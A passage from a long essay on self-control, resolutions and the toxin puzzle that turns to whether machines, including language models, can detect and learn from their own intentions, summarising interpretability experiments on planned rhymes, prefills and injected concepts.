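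She can't make all four choices today, however, so the comparison matters to her only if today's choice is evidence about the others. Ainslie argues that it is good evidence, because tomorrow she will have much the same desires and face the same kind of reward. The connection is clearer still if she has a personal rule, such as "I always wait", since taking the 6 today would show that she does not follow it.

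The evidence has to be fairly strong. Let g be the amount by which waiting today, rather than taking the 6, raises the probability that she will wait on each later day. By today's values, waiting on all three later days is worth 7.83 and taking the smaller reward on all three is worth 6.50, a difference of 1.33. Waiting today gives her 1 less, so it is worthwhile only if 1.33g exceeds 1, that is, if g exceeds 0.75. If she expects ten daily choices instead of four, g need only exceed about 0.28. Ainslie's method therefore suits temptations that will recur many times.

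*Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) models why people would learn about themselves from their own actions. People remember their past motives and feelings imperfectly. A month from now, the woman may recall that she took the smaller reward but not how badly she wanted it, so she will have to judge her willpower by what she did. She thus acquires a reputation with herself, and a lapse becomes a precedent that weakens her later restraint.

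For example, suppose she is either strong-willed, and waits 90 per cent of the time, or weak-willed, and waits 30 per cent of the time, and at first she thinks the two equally likely. If she waits today, the probability that she is strong-willed rises to 0.45/0.60 = 0.75, and she can expect to wait on 75 per cent of later days. If she takes the 6, that probability falls to 0.05/0.40 = 0.125, and she can expect to wait on only 37.5 per cent of later days. The difference between these two rates of waiting, g, is 0.375. That is enough to justify waiting today if she expects ten choices, but not if she expects four.

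An obvious objection is that one lapse does not cause the next. The woman in the example is already either strong-willed or weak-willed, and waiting today cannot change that. If she waits to get good news about her character, she is like the man who gives up smoking to avoid learning that he has a gene for cancer. According to causal decision theory, she should take the 6 whichever kind of person she is.

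In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a lapse today does make later lapses more likely, because people's beliefs about their own willpower affect what they do. If the woman expects to give in next week whatever happens, she has little reason to put up with the discomfort of resisting tonight. Remembering a lapse leads her to expect more of them, which weakens her reason to resist the next time. Bénabou and Tirole find that the self-control a person can achieve rises with self-confidence and falls with earlier external constraints. The effect of constraints makes sense if people learn about their willpower only when they could have given in. A child whose parents lock the sweets away, for example, does not find out whether she could have left them alone.

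This reply works only for an agent that will remember today's choice and be influenced by the memory. The influence may also be weaker than a tempted person tends to tell himself. Holton says that a smoker who wants to use his desire to quit as a reason to refuse one cigarette must believe that he will quit for good if he refuses it and that he won't quit if he smokes it. The first belief is doubtful because resolutions may get harder to keep over the first few weeks. The second is doubtful because many people quit only after several attempts.

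People also find exceptions. Smoking a cigarette on one's birthday is poor evidence about what one will do on the other 364 days, and someone who badly wants a cigarette can usually think of something special about today. Bénabou and Tirole's agents can similarly distort their memories and explanations of past lapses. A rule with no exceptions prevents this, but it may be worse than the temptation. Bénabou and Tirole use such rules to explain compulsive behaviour, including miserliness, workaholism and anorexia. A miser who sees one restaurant meal as the first of hundreds will refuse it even when he can easily afford it.

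### The standing resolution

The smoker could also refuse without working out what his urge or his choice is evidence of. He decided last month not to smoke, and he does not reconsider. Holton calls such a decision a resolution, an intention that the agent forms partly to defeat contrary desires he expects to have.

Holton explains how a resolution can withstand a strong desire by distinguishing reconsidering the resolution from merely rehearsing it. Someone who fully reconsiders a resolution suspends it while he makes up his mind, and by then the desire may be too strong for him to restore it. Holton compares this to taking the bolts out of a sluice gate just to feel the force of the water. But a smoker who has resolved to quit can't put cigarettes out of his mind altogether, since he has to notice if he picks one up from habit. He therefore needs to rehearse the resolution, reminding himself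 of it and perhaps of his reasons for it, without asking whether to keep it.

Holton finds support in Walter Mischel's experiments with young children. A child could ring a bell at any time and get one cookie, or wait for an adult to return and get two. Children who could see the two cookies were far worse at waiting than children who couldn't, though Mischel had expected the opposite. Seeing the single cookie was just as bad. The children who managed to wait sang, covered their eyes or played with their hands and feet, and occasionally told themselves quietly that they were waiting for two cookies. Holton thinks that seeing the cookies made children reconsider. It may instead have made them hungrier, and the experiments he describes do not show which explanation is right.

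Holton also argues that willpower is a separate mental faculty, which tires with use like a muscle. He relies on studies of "ego depletion", such as one in which people who had made themselves eat radishes instead of chocolates gave up sooner on a set of puzzles. That evidence now looks weak, because a replication by 23 laboratories, published in 2016, found an effect close to zero. His claim about reconsideration does not depend on it, though, because the depletion studies do not test that claim, as he pointed out.

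If he is right about reconsideration, Pearl's advice to think hard about the reasons behind an urge carries a risk. The smoker may start by asking why he wants a cigarette and end by asking whether to have one. He can reduce the risk by treating only the first question as open.

In his book, Holton treats a resolution as a pair of intentions, such as one not to smoke and another not to let temptation weaken the first. Liberman doubts that a resolution can resist temptation as Holton claims, because temptation can weaken the second intention as easily as the first. Holton could reply that a resolution also needs willpower to support it, but he would then have to explain what willpower is without relying on the studies of depletion.

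#### Is it rational to keep a resolution?

Even if people can act on an old decision against their present judgement, it is not obvious that they should. Holton imagines a young, fit smoker who would enjoy her usual morning cigarette and come to almost no harm from it. She has a reason to go without it if she has resolved to give up today, but not if she has resolved to give up next week. The resolution seems to create a reason out of nothing. Bratman calls this bootstrapping and thinks it is impossible, because otherwise people could give themselves a reason to do anything just by intending to do it.

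Holton answers that her resolution gives her a reason not to reconsider. If she does reconsider, her earlier decision is just one consideration among many, and she might reasonably smoke. His justification for not reconsidering is practical. He thinks people who tend not to reconsider their resolutions generally serve their own long-term goals better, though he does not try to prove it.

Bratman thinks it can be rational to stick to a decision even after reconsidering it. *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (Bratman, 2005) describes a diner whose policy is to drink only one glass of wine, because a second would ruin his evening's work. When someone offers him a second glass, he prefers to drink it, just this once. Bratman first argues that the policy better represents where the diner stands, because it organises his thoughts and actions over many evenings, whereas his present preference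 concerns a single glass.

Bratman's other argument concerns regret. He thinks there is a presumption in favour of an existing policy, because plans are useful only if they are fairly stable. Normally a contrary judgement at the time of action overrides this presumption, and ignoring that judgement would be "policy worship". But the diner knows that he would regret the second glass and be glad to have refused it. Because he cares how he will see the matter later, this knowledge undermines his present ranking, and he can rationally keep to his policy.

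In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman (1999) uses regret to develop a middle position between two simpler theories of planning, sophistication and resolution. Alberts explains these theories in *Bratman on Intending* with the example of Ann, who likes to read after dinner but can't concentrate if she has had more than one beer. After the first beer, she always prefers a second to her book. According to sophistication, she should adopt only plans that she will still favour when the time comes, so she cannot even plan to stop at one. According to resolution, she should carry out any plan that was best when she made it, unless something unexpected happens or her basic values change. Under Bratman's regret condition, she should stop at one beer because she would later regret the second, but she need not carry out every plan she has made.

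#### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case where keeping a resolution seems pointless. A billionaire offers a man a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, he intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make him painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check whether he has the intention, and if he does, the money will be in his account by morning. He is then free to change his mind and not drink the toxin.

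He would gladly be ill for a day for a million dollars, but by the afternoon he will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin won't change that. At midnight he knows that when the afternoon comes, he will have a good reason not to drink it and no reason to drink it. If he plans to change his mind in the morning, he does not intend to drink it. The contract also forbids tricks such as hiring a hypnotist, or a gunman who will shoot him if he doesn't drink.

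Kavka concludes that people cannot intend whatever they like, just as they cannot believe whatever they like. Their intentions depend on their reasons for acting, and the man has reasons to have the intention but none to carry it out. *So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?* reports that several philosophers reject this kind of explanation, because they think people can sometimes form an intention for benefits that come merely from having it.

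The puzzle shows why a resolution not to smoke is easier to justify than an intention to drink the toxin. The smoker benefits from not smoking, not just from having resolved not to, and he will be glad tomorrow if he keeps his resolution. The man with the toxin would not regret not drinking it, so on Bratman's view he has no reason to go through with his plan. Holton agrees that the man should abandon the plan if he reconsiders it, but finds it harder to say whether he should reconsider. The intention no longer serves a purpose, which is normally a good reason to reconsider. But the man wants to reconsider because he wants to avoid being ill, which is the desire his intention had to overcome.

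Holton suggests that the answer depends on how common such offers are. In a world where people got the necessities of life only by intending to endure pointless suffering later, parents would sensibly teach their children never to reconsider such intentions. Someone who receives a single offer from a billionaire has no such habit and cannot acquire it by midnight. Some everyday cases are closer to this imaginary world. For example, two neighbours may agree to help each other move house, one this week and the other next week. The one who gets help first gains nothing further by keeping his side of the bargain, but his neighbour would never have helped him if she had expected him to reconsider.

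#### The charge of rigidity

An agent that refuses to reconsider may keep a resolution it ought to abandon. Holton accepts that this would be stubbornness rather than strength of will, as when the man in the water experiment refuses to drink however thirsty he gets. Yao's *Strong-willed Akrasia* discusses people who show strength of will in acting against their own best judgement. An example might be a dieter who keeps to his diet through sheer determination even though his doctor has convinced him that he is now underweight.

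Holton replies that a resolution gives a reason against reconsidering only when the urge to reconsider comes from a desire that the resolution was meant to defeat, and that even this reason can give way in very unusual circumstances. This answers the case of the dieter, because his doctor's advice is new information. The case of the thirsty man is harder, because the thirst that his resolution was meant to defeat is also what should make him stop. To recognise that his circumstances are unusual, he has to consider what his thirst indicates, and a resolute person tries to avoid that sort of thinking.

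He could lower this risk by settling the exceptions in advance, for example by resolving to go without water for two days unless he becomes dizzy. He would then only have to notice whether he was dizzy, rather than weigh the value of the experiment against a glass of water while desperate for one. But he can do this only for dangers he has thought of.

### What each method requires of an agent

To treat an urge as a symptom, an agent must detect its present inclination before acting and know which circumstances tend to accompany that inclination. It does not need to predict its later choices, so the method could help even with its last decision. This is the only method considered here that uses an intention as evidence about the circumstances, as Pearl proposed.

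An agent can set itself a precedent without knowing what caused its urge. It needs to predict its later choices, recognise them as similar to this one, and expect to remember what it did. Suppose a program faced the same temptation a thousand times but lost all memory after each one. Its choice might still be excellent evidence of its other choices, because the same code would run each time. But a lapse could not discourage it later, so if it followed causal decision theory, it would have no reason to resist for the sake of the precedent.

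An agent with a resolution does not have to make either inference when tempted. It needs a commitment that continues to control its behaviour after its judgement has changed, and it must notice when it is about to break that commitment. A resolution is therefore useful when temptation has distorted the agent's reasoning, which both other methods rely on, but it is also hard to correct if it is mistaken.

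The smoker can avoid some of these difficulties by doing the reasoning early. On a calm afternoon he can work out that his urges usually come on risky evenings, and resolve to refuse a cigarette whenever he feels an urge. When the urge comes, he only has to recognise it. Holton cites evidence from the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer that resolutions are far more effective when people have also decided how to carry them out. The thirsty man could also reason ahead, but he should resolve to drink.

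## What agency and self-awareness this ability requires

In *The Book of Why*, Pearl sketches a machine that could learn from its intentions as the smoker learns from his urge. Its software would have at least three parts: a causal model of the world, a causal model of the software itself (which may be quite rough), and a memory of how the machine's intentions have matched later events.

### Pearl's three parts

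The machine uses its model of the world to predict the likely results of each available act. The smoker's model includes the fact that one cigarette on a stressful evening tends to lead to many more.

The machine's model of its own software connects its intentions with their causes. In the smoker's very simple version, his urges are much more common on risky evenings than on safe ones. He can therefore reason backwards from an urge to the kind of evening he is having, without a detailed model of his brain.

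The memory supplies the data, so it has to record what the machine intended, what it did and how things turned out. A machine that always did what it intended would have no records of what happens when it does something else. Pearl thinks children solve this problem by playing. They know what they are supposed to do, do something else for fun, and watch what happens. This is a crude version of the experiment that randomises actions within each group of intentions.

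With enough records, a machine can do well without a model of itself, as long as its intentions keep arising in the same way. Causal Thompson sampling does very well in the casino with no model of how gamblers form their intentions, only a table of results for each pair of intended and realised actions. But such a table can mislead when intentions start to arise in a new way. Suppose the smoker begins taking a medicine that gives him an urge every evening. His records imply that an urge means a 69 per cent chance that the evening is risky, and that a cigarette is worth about −1.77. If he knows what the medicine does, he will realise that tonight's urge is no evidence of risk. The chance is then 20 per cent, as on an average evening, and the cigarette is worth +0.2, leaving aside the harm to his lungs. With records alone, he would need many more evenings to find this out.

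Pearl leaves the hardest components unspecified. None of the three parts detects the machine's intention. Pearl does not say when during deliberation the machine should read its intention, although in the coin game the timing can determine whether acting against that intention helps or hurts. He also does not say how the machine would update its model of itself as training changed its software. Nothing in the design lets the machine's conclusions affect its actions.

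### McCarthy's robots

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, had already considered in more detail what a robot should know about itself. In *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (1995), he described consciousness of self as having certain kinds of facts about one's own mental processes. He wanted programs to store what they know as sentences in a logical language. A program could reason only with the sentences in a particular part of its memory, which he called its consciousness.

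In a review of a book by the physicist Roger Penrose, McCarthy (1995), in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs*, lists things that a robot should be able to observe about itself. They include:

- the position of its body and the state of its power supply
- whether it knows something, such as a telephone number, or could work it out
- its goals and its intentions
- how it arrived at its beliefs, and why it does not believe certain other things
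- which goals it can currently achieve, and what choices it has.

The second item is difficult because the robot would have to prove that its knowledge is consistent before it could prove that the number does not follow from that knowledge. Kurt Gödel showed that a system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. McCarthy therefore lets the robot draw a weaker conclusion, that if its knowledge is consistent, the number does not follow from it. Pearl's machine could use the same ability to decide when to consult an intention, because an intention is useful only if it provides information that the machine's deliberation does not.

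McCarthy also wants the robot to keep a journal of physical and intellectual events. If the journal included the intentions the robot observed, it could serve as the memory Pearl describes. But McCarthy mentions a different use for those intentions, letting the robot treat some possibilities as irrelevant. For example, a robot that intends to take the train need not check whether the car has petrol. This use is closer to Bratman's view of what intentions are for than to Pearl's.

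In *Free Will – Even for Robots*, McCarthy (2000) distinguishes what an agent can do from what it will do. He represents the world as simple deterministic machines that send each other signals. To find out what one machine can do, he replaces its outgoing signals with signals supplied from outside. The machine can bring about a result if some sequence of these signals would produce it.

In his example, the first machine's opening signal adds 2 to a number held by the second. The number starts at 0 and can never fall, so it will never be 1. If the opening signal had added 1 instead, the number would have become 1, so the first machine can make the number 1 but won't. A third machine can't, because its signals could only add to the 2 that the first machine adds.

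Replacing a machine's output with a value from outside is an intervention. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes used such replacements to explain "can" in 1969, decades before Pearl introduced do(x). Pearl's machine has to evaluate do(x) for every act it could perform and know which act it intends.

What a person can do depends on where one makes the cut. If the cut is at his joints, he can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would get him over. If it is where nerve signals reach his muscles, he cannot jump that high, but he can ride a unicycle without having learned how. If it is at an imagined organ that makes decisions and passes them to the rest of the brain, he cannot dial the President's private number, because he does not know it. McCarthy thinks each of these senses of "can" is useful, but notes that one could keep narrowing the sense until a person can do only what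 he actually does, which would leave the smoker no alternative to consider.

McCarthy also gives logical rules for a robot that can represent "I can, but I won't". The robot infers that it won't perform an action if it can achieve something better. These rules don't meet Pearl's challenge, because the robot must work out which action is better before it can infer what it will do, so it can't learn from its intention which one is better. McCarthy comes closer to Pearl's idea when he calls himself "a sucker for knight forks" who needs to think more in such chess positions, because he treats his attraction to a kind of move as a reason to distrust it.

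### Agency without a model of oneself

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton and colleagues define agency without requiring self-knowledge. They propose that, roughly, an agent is a system that would change its policy, the rule that determines what it does in each situation, if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to reduce the flow of water through a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change its size if the pipe were wider.

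An ordinary thermostat also fails this test. Suppose it switches on a heater whenever a room is below 20 degrees. If someone replaces the heater with a cooling unit, the thermostat will still switch the unit on when the room is cold, and the room will get colder.

A slightly better thermostat comes close to counting as an agent. Every morning it runs the unit for ten minutes and records the change in temperature, b. For the rest of the day, it switches the unit on whenever b × (20 − T) is positive, where T is the current temperature. If the unit is a heater that adds 2 degrees, a room at 17 degrees gives 2 × 3 = 6, and the thermostat switches it on. If the unit is a cooler that removes 2 degrees, the same room gives −6, and the thermostat leaves it off. One could object that the full rule, including the morning test, is the same in both cases. Whether the thermostat counts as an agent therefore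 depends on whether its policy is the full rule or only the part that the test adjusts.

This thermostat stores a fact about its surroundings and has no model of itself. If it is an agent, then an agent does not have to use its intentions as evidence. Using them does not guarantee agency in this sense either. A program with a fixed table of payouts might act against its inclinations in the casino and keep doing so after the managers changed the odds. Pearl's machine would pass the test if it could update its model of the world.

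### Free will

The philosopher Christian List sets a more demanding standard. List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that a system has free will if it meets three conditions:

- Intentional agency: it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: it sometimes has more than one course of action open to it.
- Causal control: its beliefs, desires and intentions are what make the difference to its actions.

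List decides whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether treating it as an agent that makes choices explains its behaviour better than treating it as a mechanism. A thermostat and a simple chess program do not qualify, because a mechanical explanation works just as well and is simpler. But McCarthy grants a chess program a little free will because it considers alternatives.

List thinks the relevant description for agency is of a system's beliefs and goals, not its circuits. That description may leave several next actions possible even when an exact description of the circuits leaves only one. He therefore does not require an agent to be unpredictable or to have indeterministic circuits.

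None of his conditions requires an agent to use its intentions as evidence. A committee member who raises her arm to vote yes acts on her beliefs and desires, could have kept her arm down, and would not have raised it without the intention. She does not need to infer anything from that intention.

A system can use an intention as evidence without being an intentional agent in List's sense. A few lines of code could store a program's next move, look up how well that move usually turns out, and sometimes replace it. Such a program would be simpler to explain mechanically than in terms of intentions.

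An agent with this ability may still have no alternatives, because it can consider options that it does not have. For example, a man who does not know that the door is locked can consider whether to leave the room. If a machine overrides its inclination, the inclination alone did not determine its action. But a machine with a fixed rule of opposing every inclination has no more options than one with a fixed rule of following them.

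The connection with causal control is closer, because Pearl's challenge requires an agent's conclusions to change what it does. If the smoker puts the cigarette down because he has concluded that the evening is risky, he has control over this action, provided that his conclusion counts as a belief.

List also suggests that people who act from compulsion do not meet his conditions, but it is not obvious which one they fail. An addict's craving is a desire, and he would not take the drug without it, so his desire seems to control his action.

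### Second-order desires

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) offers a way to describe what the addict lacks. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as take a drug, and a second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, another desire. Frankfurt was especially interested in second-order volitions, which are desires for a particular desire to be the one that moves a person to act.

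Frankfurt describes a doctor who treats addicts and wants to crave the drug so that he can understand his patients better. This is a second-order desire but not a second-order volition, because he does not want the craving to make him take the drug. An unwilling addict has conflicting desires to take the drug and to resist it, and he wants the desire to resist to win. When he takes the drug, he acts on a desire that he did not want to be moved by. Frankfurt calls someone with no second-order volitions a wanton. A wanton addict may have conflicting desires, but he does not care which one wins. Frankfurt thinks second-order volitions are essential to being a person, and that someone's will is free if he can have the will he wants.

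Using an intention as evidence is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a second-order volition. The unwilling addict can want his craving not to move him to act without inferring anything from it. A gambler who treats his inclination as evidence and switches machines may want only money and not care which of his desires moves him. Even a wanton, who has no second-order volitions, could learn that his cravings tend to come on dangerous evenings and stay home when he feels one.

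Pearl's smoker treats his urge to smoke as evidence about his circumstances, while Frankfurt's unwilling addict objects to being governed by his urge. Both abilities require an agent to represent what is moving it to act. One could find out which kind of reason a smoker has for refusing a cigarette by convincing him that smoking tonight is perfectly safe. He will now smoke if he was refusing only because of what his urge indicated, but he still has a reason to refuse if he objects to being moved by it.

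Pearl's account of wrongdoing does not include second-order desires. In the interview with Quanta Magazine, he describes a person as having one software module that lets him satisfy his greed and others, such as compassion, that instruct him to follow society's norms. On this account, a robot would be capable of evil if it consistently ignored the second kind. A wanton, an agent with no second-order volitions, could have all of these modules too, because a second-order volition also requires wanting one module to prevail over another.

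### Self-modelling and experience

Pearl's phrase "a level of self-awareness (if not consciousness)" leaves open whether a machine that met his challenge would experience anything. A self-model represents some of a system's own states and their causes. A system has conscious experience, in the sense used here, if there is something it is like to be that system, as there is something it is like to feel a craving. The four abilities in Pearl's challenge concern what a machine represents, infers and does, so an engineer could check for all of them without learning whether the machine felt anything.

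Pearl expects robots to have at least a working equivalent of the sensation of free will. He told Quanta Magazine that the first sign would be robot footballers telling each other "You should have passed me the ball," and the next would be that they played better. Such remarks are now weak evidence, because language models can copy them from human writing. In the Causal Bandits Podcast interview, Pearl called free will an illusion that must have some survival value, and predicted that machines would act as though they had it. *Simple Deterministic Free Will* (McCarthy, 2002) attributes the sensation to an agent's ability to inspect the options it has identified before it chooses. Both accounts suggest why a machine might represent itself as free, but a machine could do so without feeling free.

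List distinguishes free will from consciousness. He thinks an agent could in principle meet his three conditions without experiencing anything, and gives the example of a philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that behaves like a person but has no experiences. He also thinks a passive subject could have experiences without controlling anything. McCarthy (1995, revised until 2002), in his paper on conscious robots, remarks that if believers in qualia, the felt qualities of experience, are right, robots apparently will not need qualia to behave as humans do.

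If McCarthy is right about this, no behavioural test can settle the question. Success at Pearl's task is evidence of experience only if machines with experiences are more likely to succeed than machines without them. If both are equally likely to succeed, the result should not change an observer's confidence that a machine has experiences.

Success at Pearl's task is more relevant to consciousness on other theories. On David Rosenthal's higher-order theory, a mental state is conscious when its owner has a suitable thought about being in it, one that does not seem to the owner to come from inference. A machine with such a thought about its own intention would meet the main requirement, if its internal states count as thoughts and intentions. On Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to processes such as memory, reasoning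 and speech. If a machine could remember its intention, reason from it and act on the result, the intention would have some of this availability. The philosopher Daniel Dennett rejects the idea of zombies, so he would not accept that a machine could have every ability of a conscious person and still lack experience, but Pearl's task tests only a few of those abilities.

Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how the physical parts of a system affect one another, so two systems can run the same program while differing greatly in how conscious they are. Under this theory, an ordinary digital computer could meet Pearl's challenge while having almost no conscious experience, so its success would be little evidence of consciousness. Tononi and his colleagues also connect free will with consciousness, so they would not accept List's separation of the two.

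Failing Pearl's task would not show that a machine lacks experience. A newborn baby presumably cannot reason from its own intentions, but few people would conclude that it feels no pain.

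## Whether language models know what they intend

Pearl's sketch of a machine that learns from its intentions has no part that detects them. Nobody designed such a part for language models either, though they may have acquired one in training. To find out, researchers have to test whether something like an intended action exists inside a model before it acts, whether the model can report it, and whether the model uses this knowledge to decide what to do.

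A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it passes the text so far through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and the last layer gives a probability for every possible next token. The most likely next token is the model's intended action in a trivial sense, but the model selects it only an instant before writing it. A word it is going to write several words later is a better candidate for an intention, because the model could still write something else.

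### Planned words

In 2025, researchers at the AI company Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's models, write rhyming couplets to see whether it chose rhyming words in advance. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." The researchers used a tool to break the model's activations down into features, patterns that each correspond to a recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

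The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" feature, and the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the change affected the middle of the line as well as its last word. They also injected the feature for "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. Changing the plan at other tokens in the carrot couplet had no effect.

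If I stands for the planned word, injecting "green" is the intervention do(I = green). It leaves the first line of the poem unchanged but changes what the model writes next. The planned word is therefore a cause of what the model writes, unlike the detective's list in Anscombe's example, which is only a forecast.

The researchers found planned words in only about half the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or their tool may have missed some plans. In *What's the Plan*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) add that the evidence consisted of a few examples from one closed model, so outsiders could not reproduce it. They tested 23 open models with a simpler method. To steer a model from rhymes with "sick" to rhymes with "pain", they averaged its activations at the end of first lines that rhyme with "pain" and subtracted the average for "sick". They then added a multiple of the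 difference to the activations at a single token of a new couplet.

Most of the models then rhymed with the new sound about as often as they normally rhymed with the old one. The rest of the line changed too. One model had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing", but when steered towards words like "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light." Maar and colleagues also removed the last word of each second line, hid the first line, and had the model complete the second. Every model picked a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words had been leading up to that rhyme.

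Most of this steering changed activations at the last word of the first line, so it may have altered the model's representation of that line's final sound rather than a plan formed in response to it. *Where's the Plan* (Ma and Rui, 2026) therefore examined the line break separately, using simple classifiers trained to predict the coming rhyme from a model's activations. In the largest model of each of three families, the classifiers did much better at the line break than at later positions in the second line.

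They then replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63 per cent of the lines then ended with the other couplet's rhyme. This figure is rough (95 per cent confidence interval 48 to 78) because it comes from five pairs of prompts. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect, although the classifiers could identify the rhyme from the activations at the line break. Those models still relied on the last word of the first line.

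A model can therefore contain information about a future word without that information affecting what it writes. An intended action has to affect the action the model actually takes, so only the second kind of experiment can show that a model has an intended action. Experiments of this kind have shown this for Gemma-3-27B and, in some poems, for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

No model in these experiments was asked what it was planning, and a model may be unable to describe a process it uses. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by estimating the rough size of the sum along one path and working out its last digit along another. When asked how it had got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, as children learn at school.

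### Did the model mean to say that?

Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model can tell an answer it intended from one that someone else put in its mouth. This is easy to arrange, because an experimenter can write all or part of a model's answer and have the model continue from there. Researchers call the inserted text a prefill. The test goes as follows:

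1. The experimenter asks the model which word it thinks of when it reads a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly."
2. Instead of letting it answer, the experimenter inserts an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer.
3. The experimenter asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident. The model typically replies that it was an accident.
4. The experimenter repeats the conversation, but this time adds the activation pattern for "bread" while the model is reading the sentence, before the inserted answer. The model is now more likely to reply that it meant to say "bread", and it makes up a reason.

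To get the pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it answered the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for many other words.

The model's reply to the question in step 3 changes because the model uses activations from before the inserted word. The conversation contains exactly the same words in both versions, so if the model only reread it and worked out what it would probably have said, the answer would be the same. One could similarly show that a witness relies on his notebook by altering an entry and seeing whether his testimony changes.

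Lindsey ran the test on 50 random pairs of sentence and word, and another model judged the replies. As a control, Lindsey added the pattern for a different word to check whether the disturbance alone explained the result, and it did not. Adding the right pattern only after the inserted answer, while the model was reading the follow-up question, did not have a similar effect. Of the Claude models tested, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 showed the effect most strongly, and many others showed it less strongly.

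This is the best evidence so far that a language model can report an intended action by introspection. But the added pattern may represent something slightly different from "I am about to say bread". If it made the model treat bread as relevant to the sentence, the word would seem a sensible answer even if the model remembered no intention. Lindsey took the pattern from a moment when the model was about to talk about bread, which favours the view that it represents an intention, but acknowledges that such patterns may carry other meanings.

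The model also answers the question only after the word is in place, like Pearl's footballer explaining his pass after the match. The activations it uses existed earlier, so it might have been able to use them sooner, but the test does not show that it could.

A model that correctly disowns a prefill does not necessarily know what it intended to write. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that leading models do better than chance at distinguishing their own earlier text from inserted or edited text. But they may be relying on superficial clues such as style or formatting rather than on knowledge of their intentions.

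Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, tried to identify what a model compares when it disowns a prefill. They repeatedly asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model trained to act as an assistant, to think of a food and explain why it was interesting. The model settled on a few foods far more consistently than a version without that training. When they started the trained model's answer with "Haggis is", its predictions for the rest of the answer were less certain than when they had asked about haggis directly. The version without the training showed the opposite pattern. The trained model therefore seems to settle on a topic before it writes its first word.

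They next told the model to answer and then state whether someone else had written the opening of its answer. As a model reads, it stores results for each token and uses them later. G. and Lindsey replaced the stored results for "Think of a food" with those for "Describe haggis". When "Haggis is" had been inserted at the start of the answer, this replacement made the model stop reporting the insertion. Across five topics, the probability the model gave to an insertion fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to below 0.01 in four topics and 0.16 in the other.

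The replacement also produced false alarms, in which the model had freely chosen another food but reported that someone had inserted its opening. This happened in all eight subjects tested, although not at every point where the replacement was tried. The replacement could work even after the model had finished its answer, so the model seems to make the comparison only when it is about to give its verdict.

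G. and Lindsey interpret the stored results as the model's intention, but those results also contain the question. A model that has the request "Describe haggis" in memory has good reason to disown an answer about pizza, even if it doesn't remember what it intended. Lindsey's earlier test is better in this respect because it leaves the original sentence in place and adds only a concept.

### Noticing an injected thought

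In another of Lindsey's tests, the model has to notice the added concept itself. The experimenter tells the model that a "thought" about some word will be injected into its activations on half the trials, and asks whether it detects one and what it is about. For a report to count as introspective in this study, it has to meet four conditions:

- Accuracy: the report is true.
- Grounding: it depends on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report.
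- Internality: the state influences the report inside the model, and not through text that the model has already written and can read.
- Metacognitive representation: the model registers that it is in the state, rather than just putting the state into words.

The last condition excludes a model that starts a sentence with "I am thinking about" and then writes "love" only because someone has stimulated that concept. Such a model has no information about its own state until it has written the word. Lindsey did not directly find an internal representation of the model's own state. But asking the model whether anything unusual is happening, yes or no, provides indirect evidence of one, since being more likely to write "love" would not by itself lead the model to answer yes.

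Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept on about 20 per cent of trials, at the best layer and strength. On 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models raised a false alarm, so their true false-alarm rates are probably below about 3 per cent. Some variants Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals raised many false alarms. Models that had completed only the first stage of training, predicting text, did no better with an injection than without one.

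To check whether injections simply make a model more inclined to say yes, Lindsey injected concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer is no, such as whether penguins live at the North Pole, and found no increase in affirmative answers. The model's ability to detect an injected concept does depend on how the experimenter asks. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, an injection raised its rate of affirmative answers from 20 to 42 per cent, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the concept.

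Such rare knowledge can still be useful if it is accurate. Suppose an agent in the coin game detects its inclination in a fifth of the rounds, is always right when it does, and guesses in the other rounds. It wins 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.56 of the time, compared with 0.5 if it never knows its inclination.

This works only if the agent knows which way it is inclined, and some models may not know this. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) replicated the injection test in large open models. The models could detect that something was wrong even when they could not reliably name the injected concept, and they often made up a common, concrete one instead. An agent in the coin game that noticed only that its inclination was unusual would not know which side to oppose.

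In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues also found that models detect injections fairly often, without false alarms, across a range of prompts. The ability comes mainly from the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, but that training may also hide part of it. Detection improved by about 50 per cent when the researchers removed the activation patterns that lead a model to refuse requests, and by about 75 per cent when they added a pattern trained to improve detection. A low score may therefore partly reflect a tendency to refuse such questions.

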